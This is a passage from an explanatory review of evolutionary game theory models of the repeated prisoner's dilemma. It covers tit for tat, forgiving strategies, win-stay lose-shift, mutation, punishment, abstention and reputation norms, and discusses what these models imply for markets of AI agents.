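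The payoffs in the table suggest that if TFT arrived only after ALLD had taken over, a 1% share would still be just above its barrier. They also suggest that forgiving players who arrived after TFT's rise could grow from any share. Forgiving players present from the beginning would gain nothing from starting early, but they would do no lasting harm as long as they were too few to sustain the defectors.

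The forgiving strategies' recovery depends on population size, because under proportional growth a share can become tiny without reaching zero. In Grim's version, the strategy with q = 0.1 fell to a hundredth of its original share before it recovered, and the one with q = 0.3 fell to less than a trillionth. He calculates that the first would need a population in the tens of thousands to have even one surviving member, and the second a population in the hundred trillions. In a market with 1,000 agents, the forgiving agents would be gone long before TFT had eliminated the defectors, and somebody would have to launch them again. In a finite population, forgiving agents may well have to enter late, even though they were present from the start of the simulation.

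Grim's spatial experiments fit this. He put the 121 strategies on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where each cell plays its neighbours and copies the strategy of the most successful one. Many strategies died out in the first few generations, and where generosity emerged, the usual winner forgave only one defection in ten (q = 0.1). When he introduced strategies in ways that made up for the small grid, more generous ones did better, and the best forgave two defections in three. That is twice the rate of GTFT, which forgives one in three, so GTFT's rate is optimal only under certain conditions, which also include every player meeting every other.

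### When TFT fails or ALLD comes back

Including TFT does not guarantee that GTFT will take over. Júnior and colleagues spaced the strategies evenly on a square grid and tested increasingly fine grids. Under the 1992 growth rule, GTFT won on grids with up to 13 divisions per side, or roughly 200 strategies, and ALLD won on finer ones. With another common version of the replicator equation, cooperation failed above six divisions per side. They attribute this to neighbouring strategies being nearly alike on a fine grid, which makes it easier for a less reciprocal neighbour to undo a small step towards TFT. The run with 225 strategies that ended in cooperation must have been close to the grid size at which cooperation fails.

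Starting shares matter as well. In a smaller experiment, Júnior and colleagues used four strategies with a lot of noise, versions of ALLD, ALLC, TFT and GTFT. About 82% of the starting mixes led to a population of 87% GTFT and 13% ALLC, and the others led to ALLD. When they added a fifth strategy, GTFT still won in most cases, the new strategy won in some, and ALLD won in a few.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove a version of the result for a population of ALLD, a slightly noisy TFT and a forgiving strategy. Up to a maximum level of forgiveness, there is always a range of starting mixes from which only the forgiving players survive. Just above that level, with payoffs like Axelrod's, the defectors can still die out, but TFT then remains alongside the forgiving strategy. In games where defecting gains a player more against a defector than against a cooperator, the forgiving players die out just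 above the maximum.

The outcome also depends on how consistently the defectors defect. Sigmund's analysis of the donation game implies that a retaliator can spread among near-defectors, however small its initial share, if it cooperates with them less often than they cooperate with each other. Defectors are therefore easier to displace in a sample where even the worst of them occasionally cooperate than in one that contains a nearly perfect ALLD.

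The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* repeat the simulation with other payoffs and a tiny rate of mutation, so that extinct strategies can return. In some of these runs several strategies coexist, and in some TFT fails to suppress ALLD.

One game in the notes, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, is less safe than Axelrod's because extra forgiveness pays until q reaches 1/2, but ALLD can exploit the population once q is above 1/3. Players can therefore gain individually from becoming more forgiving even when this leaves the population open to ALLD. According to the notes, if ALLD can invade the strategy with the best level of forgiveness, or the closest available one, ALLD rises again, TFT replaces it, more generous strategies replace TFT, and the cycle repeats.

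## What happens after forgiving strategies take over

GTFT remained the most common strategy in the 1992 simulation partly because no new strategy could enter. In a market where new agents keep appearing, the population can become even more forgiving. When nobody defects or makes mistakes, ALLC, which always cooperates, earns the same as GTFT, so chance alone can make it common.

A population can include some ALLC players without letting ALLD spread, but fewer if the other players are more forgiving. In very long donation games with b = 3 and c = 1, ALLD spreads once average forgiveness exceeds two thirds, the limit found earlier. ALLC can make up two thirds of the population before this happens if everyone else plays TFT, but only half if everyone else plays GTFT with q = 1/3.

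### The cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a finite population containing only ALLD, TFT and ALLC, where mutation can bring back any of the three at any time. They found that the population cycles from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD.

This model subtracts a small "complexity cost" from TFT's score because its players have to remember the partner's last move. For an AI agent, this might represent the resources needed to keep and check a record of each partner. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010) restate the model in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* with ten-round matches and Axelrod's payoffs, except that a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0.1 points instead of 0. The table gives the totals for a whole match with a complexity cost of 0.8 points, chosen here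 as an example.

| | Against ALLC | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| TFT | 29.2 | 29.2 | 8.3 |
| ALLD | 50 | 14 | 10 |

When everyone else plays ALLD, a lone TFT player earns 8.3 points a match while the defectors earn 10. TFT outscores ALLD only when it makes up about 10% of the population, so it has to reach that share by luck.

Once TFT has taken over, ALLC earns 30 points and TFT earns 29.2 because of its complexity cost. TFT's extra complexity protects it against defectors, but none are left, so ALLC spreads. Without the complexity cost, the two strategies would earn the same, and ALLC could still become common by chance, but more slowly.

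The last step, when ALLD spreads, is the quickest. Against an ALLC player, a defector earns 50 points, while a cooperator earns only 30. ALLD can spread before TFT has disappeared, as soon as ALLC makes up roughly 44% of the cooperating population.

### Where the population spends its time

Imhof and colleagues found that, averaged over time, the population can be concentrated entirely on TFT. Classical theory would predict defection, because ALLD is the only one of the three strategies that does strictly better against itself than any rival does against it.

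The takeover formula for the Moran process helps explain this. If mutations are rare, the population usually consists of a single strategy until a mutant takes over. With 100 players and a selection intensity of 0.01, the payoffs in the table give a lone TFT player a 2.1% chance of taking over from ALLD. A lone ALLC player has a 1.3% chance of taking over from TFT, and a lone ALLD player has a 13% chance of taking over from ALLC. The population therefore spends about 59% of its time in TFT, 35% in ALLD and 6% in ALLC.

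But the result depends on population size. With 1,000 players and the same intensity of selection, TFT needs about 100 players instead of about ten to get past its barrier, and its chance of taking over falls to 0.25%. The population then spends about 71% of its time in ALLD and 28% in TFT. The 2005 result is therefore much less encouraging for a large market in which new strategies are rare.

Cooperation fares even worse when players make mistakes. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) analysed the same three strategies in endless matches with occasional errors and no complexity cost. Large populations with rare mutations spend almost all of their time at ALLD. The probability that ALLC takes over from TFT stays above a fixed minimum however large the population is, because ALLC players don't get drawn into the retaliation that errors set off between TFT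 players. But TFT's chance of taking over from ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

Which strategies are included also affects the result. García and Traulsen point out that the set contains two cooperative strategies and only one that defects, which gives cooperation an unfair advantage. When they added the other strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. One of these, which cooperates once and then always defects, can become about as common as ALLD.

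The cycles are more robust than the time shares. Bladon and colleagues show that chance can keep a finite population cycling even where the equations for an infinite population settle to a steady mix. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) describe regular cycles in a model without chance effects, for some combinations of mutation rate and complexity cost. Those cycles can arise even if the only possible mutation is from one particular strategy to one other.

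### Why the starting mix is forgotten

Suppose one market starts with 100 ALLD agents and another with 100 TFT agents, and mutation can introduce every strategy in both. Eventually, the first market will also consist entirely of TFT agents. From then on, its prospects are the same as the second market's were at the start. Over a long enough period, both markets therefore spend the same share of their time in each strategy.

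Imhof and colleagues use a mathematical version of this argument in the 2007 paper, which is that a finite population with a positive mutation rate has exactly one long-run distribution. Proportional growth without mutation lacks this property, so the opening shares can permanently decide the outcome, as in the ten-round example at the beginning.

The effect of the starting strategy can take a very long time to fade, though. In the example with 100 players, if one newcomer in a thousand has a randomly chosen new strategy, a TFT mutant appears once in every 2,000 replacements on average. Only 2.1% of these mutants succeed, so TFT takes about 94,000 replacements to take over a population that starts with ALLD. If operators replace each agent once a month on average, that is nearly 80 years. In a market that starts with TFT, it would take about 125 years for ALLC to take over and let the defectors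 in.

The starting mix doesn't affect the long-run average here, but it determines what happens over any period a developer could plan for. A developer therefore can't tell whether the first agents matter from a model that reports only long-run shares. The model also needs to report how long the first defecting period lasts.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

If a cooperative population collapses because ALLC gradually spreads, a strategy that exploits ALLC might last longer. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also known as Pavlov, exploits ALLC with a simple rule. It cooperates in the first round. After that, it repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, which happens when the partner cooperated, and switches if the partner defected. So after the first round, WSLS cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

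The table shows how this works with Axelrod's payoffs. As before, each pair of letters gives the first player's move, then the second player's.

| Pairing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS and WSLS, first player defects by mistake in round 2 | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | 15 and 10 |
| WSLS and ALLC, WSLS defects by mistake in round 2 | CC | DC | DC | DC | DC | 23 and 3 |
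| WSLS and ALLD | CD | DD | CD | DD | CD | 2 and 17 |

In the first match, the player who defected by mistake earns 5 points and so defects again. The partner earned nothing and switches to defection. Both then earn only 1 point, so both switch back and cooperation resumes. After the same mistake, two TFT players would keep taking turns defecting.

The second match shows why ALLC can't gradually spread in a population of WSLS when players make mistakes. After an accidental defection, WSLS keeps defecting because it scores well by doing so, and it continues until another mistake occurs. In an endless match with rare errors, ALLC gets only 1.5 points a round from WSLS, while WSLS players get almost 3 from one another.

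In the third match, WSLS cooperates with ALLD in every second round. It defects right after being exploited, as a strict strategy would, but the mutual defection that follows counts as a loss, so it switches back to cooperation. WSLS can thus defend cooperation against ALLC, but it is poorly suited to establishing cooperation among defectors.

In another *Nature* paper, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) extended their simulations of mixed populations to include mutation and found that WSLS unexpectedly did better than TFT. They attributed this to WSLS's ability to correct mistakes and to exploit unconditional cooperators, whose presence would otherwise let defectors invade.

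### How TFT prepares the way for win-stay, lose-shift

In the donation game, two WSLS players earn b − c a round from each other. Against ALLD, a WSLS player loses c/2 a round and the defector gains b/2. If WSLS has a share x of the population, the two strategies earn the same when

x(b − c) − (1 − x)c/2 = xb/2,

which gives an invasion barrier of x = c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, WSLS needs half the population before it gains on defectors. In very long matches, GTFT with q = 1/3 needs a quarter, and TFT needs almost nothing.

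The 2007 paper compares populations with and without TFT. In a large population with only ALLD and WSLS, rare mutations and weak selection, WSLS prevails if b/c is above 3. Above this threshold, WSLS's barrier is below one half, so ALLD would have to gain more ground to displace WSLS than WSLS would to displace ALLD. Adding ALLC does not change the threshold, but stronger selection raises it to about 3.6 at most.

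When Imhof and colleagues also added TFT, the b/c threshold fell to 2, whatever the intensity of selection. WSLS then no longer has to displace ALLD itself, because TFT invades the defectors first. In endless matches with mistakes, a lone WSLS player earns as much against TFT as TFT players earn from one another, and WSLS players earn more as they start to meet each other. After that, WSLS only has to keep ALLD out, which it can do if its barrier is below 100%, meaning b/c is above 2.

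TFT is never the long-run winner in this model. The authors call it the catalyst for cooperation and WSLS the target. They also calculated examples that include GTFT, with 10,000 players. The next table gives the most common strategies in the long run, with c = 1.

| Benefit b | ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS | The same with GTFT, q = 0.1 | The same with GTFT, q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ALLD 97% | GTFT 63%, ALLD 36% | ALLD 95%, GTFT 4% |
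| 2 | ALLD 92%, WSLS 6% | GTFT 67%, ALLD 30% | GTFT 49%, ALLD 46% |
| 2.5 | WSLS 97%, ALLD 3% | WSLS 94%, ALLD 3% | WSLS 93%, GTFT 5% |
| 3 | WSLS 100% | WSLS 100% | WSLS 100% |

If cooperation brings only a small benefit, WSLS fails, but a slightly forgiving GTFT can still do well. At b = 1.5, GTFT can resist ALLD in very long matches only if its forgiveness q is at most 1/3, which explains why GTFT with q = 1/3 does so poorly there.

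This is good evidence that the presence of a strict strategy can help a more forgiving one, but weaker evidence about timing. TFT could reappear at any moment in these populations, and no run tested what would happen if it arrived late. TFT helps whenever defectors are in control, which may be long after the start.

WSLS also has limits. With Axelrod's payoffs, ALLD averages 3 points a round against it, the same as players get from mutual cooperation, and mistakes then give ALLD a slight edge. Among strategies that remember both players' last moves, Baek and colleagues found WSLS most successful when players give up little by cooperating. According to Imhof and colleagues, WSLS doesn't correct errors when players take turns. Many deals between AI agents would work that way, because one side delivers before the other pays.

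### How harmless newcomers undo cooperation

The models so far include only a handful of strategies. García and van Veelen (2018) argue in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that even a cleverer strategy could not sustain cooperation permanently, provided that mutation can produce any strategy.

Neutral mutants earn exactly as much as the residents, so they can become common by chance. ALLC is a neutral mutant in a population of TFT when nobody makes mistakes. If ALLC spreads, ALLD can invade a population that it could not have invaded before. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. According to their theoretical work, every strategy that is stable against direct invasion has some neutral mutant that lets another strategy invade.

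Even WSLS is vulnerable if no agent makes mistakes. WSLS and ALLC then cooperate in every round, so WSLS never starts exploiting ALLC, and ALLC can spread.

Indirect invasions also lead out of defection, and suspicious tit for tat is again the stepping stone. In García and van Veelen's example, the strategy that follows it cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round but copies its partner's cooperation in the second, so the second cooperative move lets both players cooperate from then on. Ordinary tit for tat would respond to the opening defection by defecting in the second round, and the two players would then take turns defecting.

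García and van Veelen's simulations use the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs and an average of four rounds per match, this newcomer earns 9 points from suspicious tit for tat and 2.25 from ALLD, while the residents earn 4 from each other. The newcomer can therefore spread once suspicious tit for tat makes up more than about 26% of the population.

García and van Veelen's simulations begin with a population made up entirely of ALLD. Strategies are finite automata with any number of internal states. A mutation can add or delete a state, change the move an automaton makes in a state, or change which state comes next. Any such strategy can therefore appear eventually, though some take many mutations. Cooperation rises, collapses and rises again. In an earlier analysis they cite, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the departures from stable strategies when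 the population was larger than 500, and for up to 100% in a population of 1,000.

They conclude that smarter strategies won't stop the cycles, and that the way new strategies arise has more influence on the level of cooperation. This shouldn't reassure or alarm anyone too much about a particular market. In theory, some sequence of newcomers can undo any cooperative strategy, but the theory doesn't predict how soon that sequence will occur.

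Complexity costs can block some of the neutral routes. Suspicious tit for tat has to remember a move and ALLD does not, so even a small payoff penalty for memory puts suspicious tit for tat at a disadvantage among defectors. *In and out of equilibrium II* shows that ALLD then has an invasion barrier that holds against every possible newcomer. Average cooperation can be anywhere between zero and its level without complexity costs, depending on the size of those costs and of the population.

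### What population structure adds

If players meet their own kind more often, the cycle shifts in favour of cooperation. In the earlier example with a complexity cost of 0.8, a TFT player needs only about 8% of its matches to be with other TFT players to have an advantage over the defectors. If a tenth of all matches are with a player's own kind, even a lone TFT player has that advantage straight away, so cooperation no longer depends on a lucky start.

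Defectors also find it harder to return. When a tenth of a defector's matches are with other defectors, it has fewer cooperators to exploit, so ALLC has to reach about 51% of the cooperators, instead of 44%, before ALLD can spread. That threshold rises to about 63% when a quarter of matches are with a player's own kind. When half are, ALLD can't spread even in a population made up entirely of ALLC.

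This fits the simulations in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, where a small amount of assortment was enough to produce high levels of cooperation. Neutral mutants still arise, but fewer of them lead to defection, and a population that falls into defection has more ways out. A market designer may get more cooperation by helping reciprocators find each other than by making the agents more sophisticated.

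### When more mutation means more cooperation

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) found in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that a moderate number of random newcomers can protect cooperation. In their simulations, a player who reconsiders its strategy picks a random one with probability u, the mutation rate. Otherwise it compares its payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy.

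With 100 players using reactive strategies, cooperation was highest when the mutation rate u was between 1% and 3%. For strategies that also remember the player's own last move, the best range was 3% to 5%. At these rates, high levels of cooperation emerged even when b was only slightly larger than c. When mutations were very rare, there was little cooperation unless b was more than twice c.

Raising the mutation rate can increase or reduce cooperation. If every choice is random, reactive players cooperate half the time on average. With a little less mutation, payoffs begin to matter, and cooperation falls almost to zero because ALLD exploits the many unconditional cooperators that mutation keeps introducing. Cooperation jumps to a high level when the mutation rate drops to around 10%, and falls again when mutations become very rare, around one in 10,000.

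To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the population to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, this GTFT must make up about 26% of the population before it gains on defectors. Steady mutation keeps adding GTFT players, which makes them more likely to reach that share. It also keeps adding a few defectors after GTFT has taken over. ALLC then loses c in each round against a defector, while GTFT loses only a tenth as much on average, so ALLC no longer spreads by chance.

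At mutation rates of roughly 2.5% to 6%, about 90% of moves in this small model were cooperative. At 0.4% or less, almost everyone defected almost all the time. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC, which always cooperates, with a second copy of ALLD, which always defects, cooperation stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. This result identifies ALLC as the cause of the collapse.

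Defectors help sustain conditional cooperation by giving players a reason to protect themselves. In the example with a complexity cost of 0.8, TFT earns more than ALLC as long as defectors make up at least 10% of the population. Below that share, players gain by dropping TFT's protection against defectors. If a market removes almost every cheat, its agents may therefore gradually lose their ability to deal with cheats.

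### Strictness as a recurring cost

If GTFT stayed in place after displacing TFT, the population would need strict agents only at the start. But if GTFT drifts into ALLC, the defectors return, and the population may need TFT again each time this happens.

In the models with mutation, TFT comes back by itself because every strategy can reappear, but a real market doesn't guarantee this. If a vendor withdraws its strict agents once everyone cooperates, and other developers copy only the agents now in use, there may be no strict agents left to start the recovery. The vendor would have to keep a strict version available, or prevent the drift by ensuring that forgiving agents still withhold cooperation from persistent defectors. It would also have to test this ability regularly, because in a market without defectors an agent that has lost it behaves the same as one that still has it.

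## When only some newcomers can appear

In the models with mutation, TFT can always return because mutation is uniform, meaning that every other strategy is equally likely to appear next, whatever the residents play. García and Traulsen dropped this assumption in their 2012 paper but kept the game, the strategies and the selection process the same, so any difference in their results comes from how new strategies enter the population.

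### Eight strategies in three digits

They used all eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. As before, the three digits give the first move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, where 0 means cooperate.

| Code | Rule | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| 000 (ALLC) | Always cooperate | Always cooperates |
| 001 (TFT) | Cooperate, then copy the partner | Always cooperates |
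| 010 | Cooperate, then do the opposite of the partner | Alternates |
| 011 | Cooperate once, then always defect | Cooperates once |
| 100 | Defect once, then always cooperate | Cooperates from round 2 |
| 101 (suspicious TFT) | Defect, then copy the partner | Always defects |
| 110 | Defect, then do the opposite of the partner | Alternates |
| 111 (ALLD) | Always defect | Always defects |

Each strategy has seven possible mutants under uniform mutation, but only three under one-bit mutation, which changes a single digit. Under one-bit mutation, ALLD can produce only 011, 101 and 110, so it cannot mutate directly into TFT.

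Two detours remain, one through 101 and one through 011. The next table shows how likely each step is in the worked example (b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds on average), with 100 players and a selection intensity of 0.01.

| Residents | Newcomer | Chance of taking over | Possible with one-bit mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | TFT | 2.7% | No |
| ALLD | 101 | 1% | Yes |
| ALLD | 011 | 0.6% | Yes |
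| 101 | TFT | 8% | Yes |
| 101 | 100 | 13% | Yes |
| 011 | TFT | 2.6% | Yes |
| TFT | ALLC | 1% | Yes |

The route through 101, the stepping stone from the earlier examples, can fail because 100 initially does even better than TFT in a population of 101. If 100 takes over, 110 can exploit it, and the population soon returns to ALLD.

TFT is still vulnerable to ALLC, which is one digit away and is now one of three possible newcomers instead of one of seven. A population of TFT therefore lasts for about 300 newcomers on average before another strategy replaces it, compared with about 425 under uniform mutation. ALLC can no longer turn directly into ALLD, but this hardly protects ALLC, since 010 cooperates with it once and then defects for the rest of the match.

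García and Traulsen found that one-bit mutation "sharply reduced" the range of selection intensities in which TFT is the most common strategy. ALLD overtook TFT at a much lower intensity than with uniform mutation, where it did so only when selection was very strong. In the worked example, switching from uniform to one-bit mutation cuts TFT's long-run share of the time from about 60% to about 40% and raises ALLD's from about 20% to nearly 40%.

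Whether similar newcomers harm cooperation depends on which strategies count as similar, and García and Traulsen note that an arbitrary choice of neighbours could change the result even more radically. Comparing their digits is a natural way to define similarity for such simple strategies. It may not be for an AI agent with written instructions, because one added sentence could turn ALLD into TFT.

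Changing the mix of newcomers can also favour cooperation. Baek and colleagues usually drew the cooperation probabilities of new strategies uniformly between 0 and 1, which produced many strategies with intermediate probabilities that could never last. When they drew mostly values near 0 or 1 instead, cooperation rose slightly for most values of the cost of cooperation. It rose much more when they also cut the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

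### When supply outweighs payoff

With only two strategies, A and B, the effect of supply has a simple formula. If mutations are rare, the population is almost always all A or all B. It switches from B to A at a rate equal to the probability that a B player produces an A mutant, μ(B→A), times the chance ρ(A) that this mutant takes over. In the long run, the ratio of time spent in A to time spent in B is therefore

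μ(B→A) ρ(A) / [μ(A→B) ρ(B)].

García and Traulsen let fitness grow exponentially with payoff. Let G be the total that A earns against A and against B, minus the total that B earns against the same two opponents. In a large population of N players with selection intensity s, the ratio ρ(A)/ρ(B) is then roughly e^(sNG/2), so A is more common in the long run if

sNG/2 + ln[μ(B→A)/μ(A→B)] > 0.

If both mutations are equally likely, the logarithm is zero and only G matters. A large enough difference in their likelihood can make up for any disadvantage in the game, as long as selection isn't infinitely strong.

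In the worked example, GTFT with q = 2/3 earns less than ALLD at every mix of the two. GTFT earns 20 points against itself and loses 7 against ALLD, while ALLD earns 21 against GTFT and nothing against itself, so G is −8. Even so, with 100 players and s = 0.01, GTFT is more common than ALLD if defectors produce GTFT mutants more than about 55 times as often as GTFT players produce defectors.

However, the formula uses only the logarithm of supply, but it multiplies G by population size. With 200 players the required ratio is about 3,000, and with 1,000 it is astronomical. TFT, with G = 16, instead has an advantage over ALLD. Even among 100 players, defecting mutants would have to be about 3,000 times as common as TFT mutants to cancel that advantage.

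Developers and platforms decide which AI agents enter a market, so a platform might test new agents and turn away defectors. If GTFT and ALLD agents would otherwise appear equally often, the platform would have to let through fewer than one defector in 55 to keep this very forgiving GTFT ahead in a market with 100 agents. In a market with 1,000 agents, no realistic test would be accurate enough. The platform would do better to change the payoffs or encourage a stricter strategy.

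By contrast, an even supply of newcomers favours neither move. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, a 2026 paper, players compare their own possible moves instead of copying others. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, a player cooperates most of the time exactly when payoffs favour cooperation. Mutation then only makes the change from defection to cooperation more gradual. Mutation biased towards one move shifts the threshold at which cooperation becomes more common.

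### Why abstainers help punishers

The second half of the 2012 paper deals with costly punishment in groups. It builds on a model from *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), in which players can opt out of the joint project.

The model draws groups of five from a population of 100. Each contributor puts 1 point into a pot, which then triples and is divided equally among the participants. A punisher also contributes, and gives up 0.3 points for each defector in the group to make that defector lose 1 point. An abstainer gets 1 point regardless of what the others do. If only one player wants to take part, there is no game, and that player also gets 1 point.

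Suppose everyone defects and a single punisher joins. The punisher contributes 1 point to its group, gets 0.6 back, and spends 1.2 to fine four defectors, so it ends up with −1.6. The fined defectors end up with −0.4, and defectors in other groups get 0. Because the punisher does worst, it can hardly ever spread.

Abstainers, by contrast, can grow from a very small number among defectors, because an abstainer's safe 1 point beats the 0 points that defectors earn from each other. Once everyone abstains, a lone punisher has no partners and no one to fine, so it also earns 1 point. Two punishers in the same group earn 2 points each, so punishers can grow from a very small number among abstainers.

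Ordinary cooperators can also start among abstainers, but defectors then displace them and the cycle begins again. Punishers resist defectors and give way only when cooperators who don't punish become common by chance, which takes much longer. The table shows the long-run shares of time when mutations are rare and uniform.

| Rules | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
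| Everyone must take part, punishment allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Abstaining allowed, no punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Abstaining allowed, punishers fine defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Abstaining allowed, punishers fine abstainers too | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

In this model, the long-run outcome depended on whether individuals could abstain, not on the starting mix. Defectors took over when participation was compulsory, even if everyone was a punisher at the start, but punishers became the most common type when it was voluntary.

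The last row is relevant to whether strictness should come first. Fining abstainers makes punishment more stable once everyone punishes, but it also makes punishment harder to establish, because the first punisher has to fine nearly everybody. The second effect is larger. Hauert and colleagues also tried fining cooperators who didn't punish, which changed little because punishers, cooperators and defectors are rarely present together.

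Frequent mutation can partly replace the option to abstain. In the compulsory game, it keeps introducing defectors, so punishers stay active and cooperators no longer gain ground just because there is nobody to fine. This resembles what Tkadlec and colleagues found for GTFT and ALLC in repeated games. They also describe an earlier model of punishment in which most players learned to defect when mutations were rare.

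### When abstainers rarely return

García and Traulsen then made mutations away from abstention rarer by a factor ε and left other mutations unchanged. They suggest that ε could reflect caution. For example, a firm whose agents do everything in-house may be slow to try a risky market, even if trading would be profitable.

The effect is easiest to calculate when selection is very strong. Defectors then always give way to abstainers, and cooperators to defectors. Among abstainers, a lone cooperator or punisher takes over half the time, since it succeeds as soon as it has one companion. Between punishers and cooperators only chance decides, so a single mutant of either type takes over from the other with probability 1/N. Balancing these flows shows that the population spends more time playing than abstaining if

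ε > 2/(N + 6).

With 100 players, the limit is about 1.9%, so abstention wins if caution makes attempts to leave it more than 53 times rarer. With 1,000 players, those attempts would have to be about 500 times rarer for abstention to win. A larger population can tolerate more caution because cooperators take longer to replace punishers by chance, so each period of punishment lasts longer.

Under the weaker selection used for the table, abstaining starts to matter at larger values of ε. Abstainers start with a 9% share of the time, and dividing by ε lengthens their periods without changing how the other three types split the remaining time. Abstainers therefore account for more than half of the total time once ε falls below about one tenth. The players who take part are as cooperative as before, but they take part less often.

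For AI agents, a default of refusing unfamiliar deals could have this effect. It helps by letting a market full of cheats empty out, but someone then has to be willing to try again. A market designer could make trying again less risky by offering small trial deals.

### How the choice of strategies can favour cooperation

A strategy that the modeller leaves out can never enter the population. García and Traulsen returned to this problem in 2025 and argued that researchers should include every strategy of the same complexity and let the dynamics determine which ones matter.

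In the three-strategy cycle, two strategies are cooperative, so a population with rare uniform mutations would spend two thirds of its time in full cooperation even if payoffs had no effect. With all eight strategies, that share falls to a quarter. Selection changes these figures, but part of the cooperation in the small model comes from which strategies the modeller included.

Spichtig and Egas (2019), in *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?*, found a similar bias in matches with a fixed number of rounds. Some earlier models included only strategies that play TFT up to a certain round and then always defect. Against an even mix of these strategies, cooperating in the first round scores higher than ALLD if r(R − P) is larger than T − S, where r is the number of rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs, three rounds are enough.

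The advantage disappears when every possible strategy is included (128 for three rounds and 32,768 for four). Every mutant that rewards cooperation is then matched by another that rewards defection in the same way. On average, the mutants' behaviour doesn't depend on what their partner does, so ALLD earns the most from them. Cooperative strategies could still invade at intermediate mutation rates, but only with the help of the mutants' descendants. They did so largely by exploiting other players' willingness to cooperate.

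The bias is modest for reciprocity, but in models of punishment, adding strategies could remove nearly all of the benefit.

### Punishment that targets cooperators

In the model with abstainers, only contributors can punish, and they can punish only defectors. In experiments, however, people who contribute little sometimes punish those who contribute a lot. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) allows every player to punish any combination of cooperators, defectors and abstainers, including none. Three ways to behave in the game and eight ways to punish make 24 strategies.

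Across 100,000 random sets of payoffs, the calculated long-run level of cooperation averaged 34% without punishment and 87% when only cooperators could punish defectors. When everyone could punish anyone, the average was again 34%, and cooperation was below 50% in more than 98% of the sets.

Punishment protects whichever strategy is already common. Abstainers can keep cooperators out by punishing them, and defectors can keep abstainers out in the same way. This blocks the way out of defection that punishers relied on in the smaller model. In the full model, players punished cooperators about as often as they punished defectors.

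High cooperation remained possible when contributions were very productive and fines were very small. In the sets with more than 65% cooperation, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all sets. So stronger sanctions don't help unless something determines who may use them and against whom.

Rand and Nowak also ran two online experiments. People who opted out of a voluntary group project contributed less when they had to take part, and punished high contributors more. This fits the model's prediction that abstainers do much of the antisocial punishing, although Rand and Nowak note that other explanations are possible.

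García and Traulsen had already tested the 24 strategies with restricted mutation in 2012. When newcomers could differ from their parents in only one respect, each strategy had five possible mutants instead of 23. Cooperators who punished others remained among the most common types, but abstainers who punished nobody became much more common than under uniform mutation.

The collapse of cooperation in the full model depends on what abstainers can do. In their 2025 paper, García and Traulsen compared the original four strategies, all 24, and a set of nine in which abstainers can neither punish nor be punished. Defectors can still punish cooperators in the set of nine, but under strong selection cooperation was as common as with the original four. Antisocial punishment therefore reduces cooperation mostly when abstainers punish or are punished.

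Whether that restriction is realistic depends on the setting. If abstainers can't see who contributed, they can't punish on that basis. In a market for AI agents, the platform could let only the parties to a deal file complaints or leave ratings. If any agent can attack any other agent's reputation, the model with 24 strategies is more realistic.

Coordinating punishment doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) found that players can come to punish together without a central authority, but antisocial and opportunistic players limit how long this lasts.

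### Controlling entry after the first day

One-bit mutation still allows every strategy to arise eventually, so the population's starting mix has no lasting effect, just as under uniform mutation. But the long-run average mix depends on the entry rule. In the worked example, changing the rule alone reduces TFT's share by a third.

A developer who releases strict agents first changes only the starting mix. Changing the long-run average requires influencing what enters later, for instance by keeping a working TFT agent available for others to copy. Otherwise, in a market of defectors where developers only make small changes to existing agents, it may take a long time for anyone to produce a TFT agent.

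These models don't show that strict agents must arrive before forgiving ones, because García and Traulsen never delayed one strategy while letting the others in. In the group game, the strategy that lets punishers spread refuses to play and punishes nobody.

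## Removing social norms one at a time from a simulated population

Researchers have tested whether a population needs strict agents by removing them from models of reputation and seeing whether cooperation still develops. Agents in these models deal mostly with strangers. An agent can't retaliate as TFT does, because it may never meet the same partner again, but it can find out how a stranger has treated other agents and help only those who have helped others. This is called indirect reciprocity.

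### Four ways to judge a donor

Each encounter is a one-sided donation game, in which only one agent (the donor) can help the other (the recipient). The other agents watch and use a rule, called a social norm, to give the donor a good or bad reputation. In the simplest models, the verdict depends on whether the donor helped and on whether the observer considers the recipient good or bad. That makes four cases with two possible verdicts each, so there are 16 norms. The codes in the table list the verdicts from left to right, with G for good and B for bad.

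| Norm | Code | Helped a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a good recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | GBBB | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | GBBG | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
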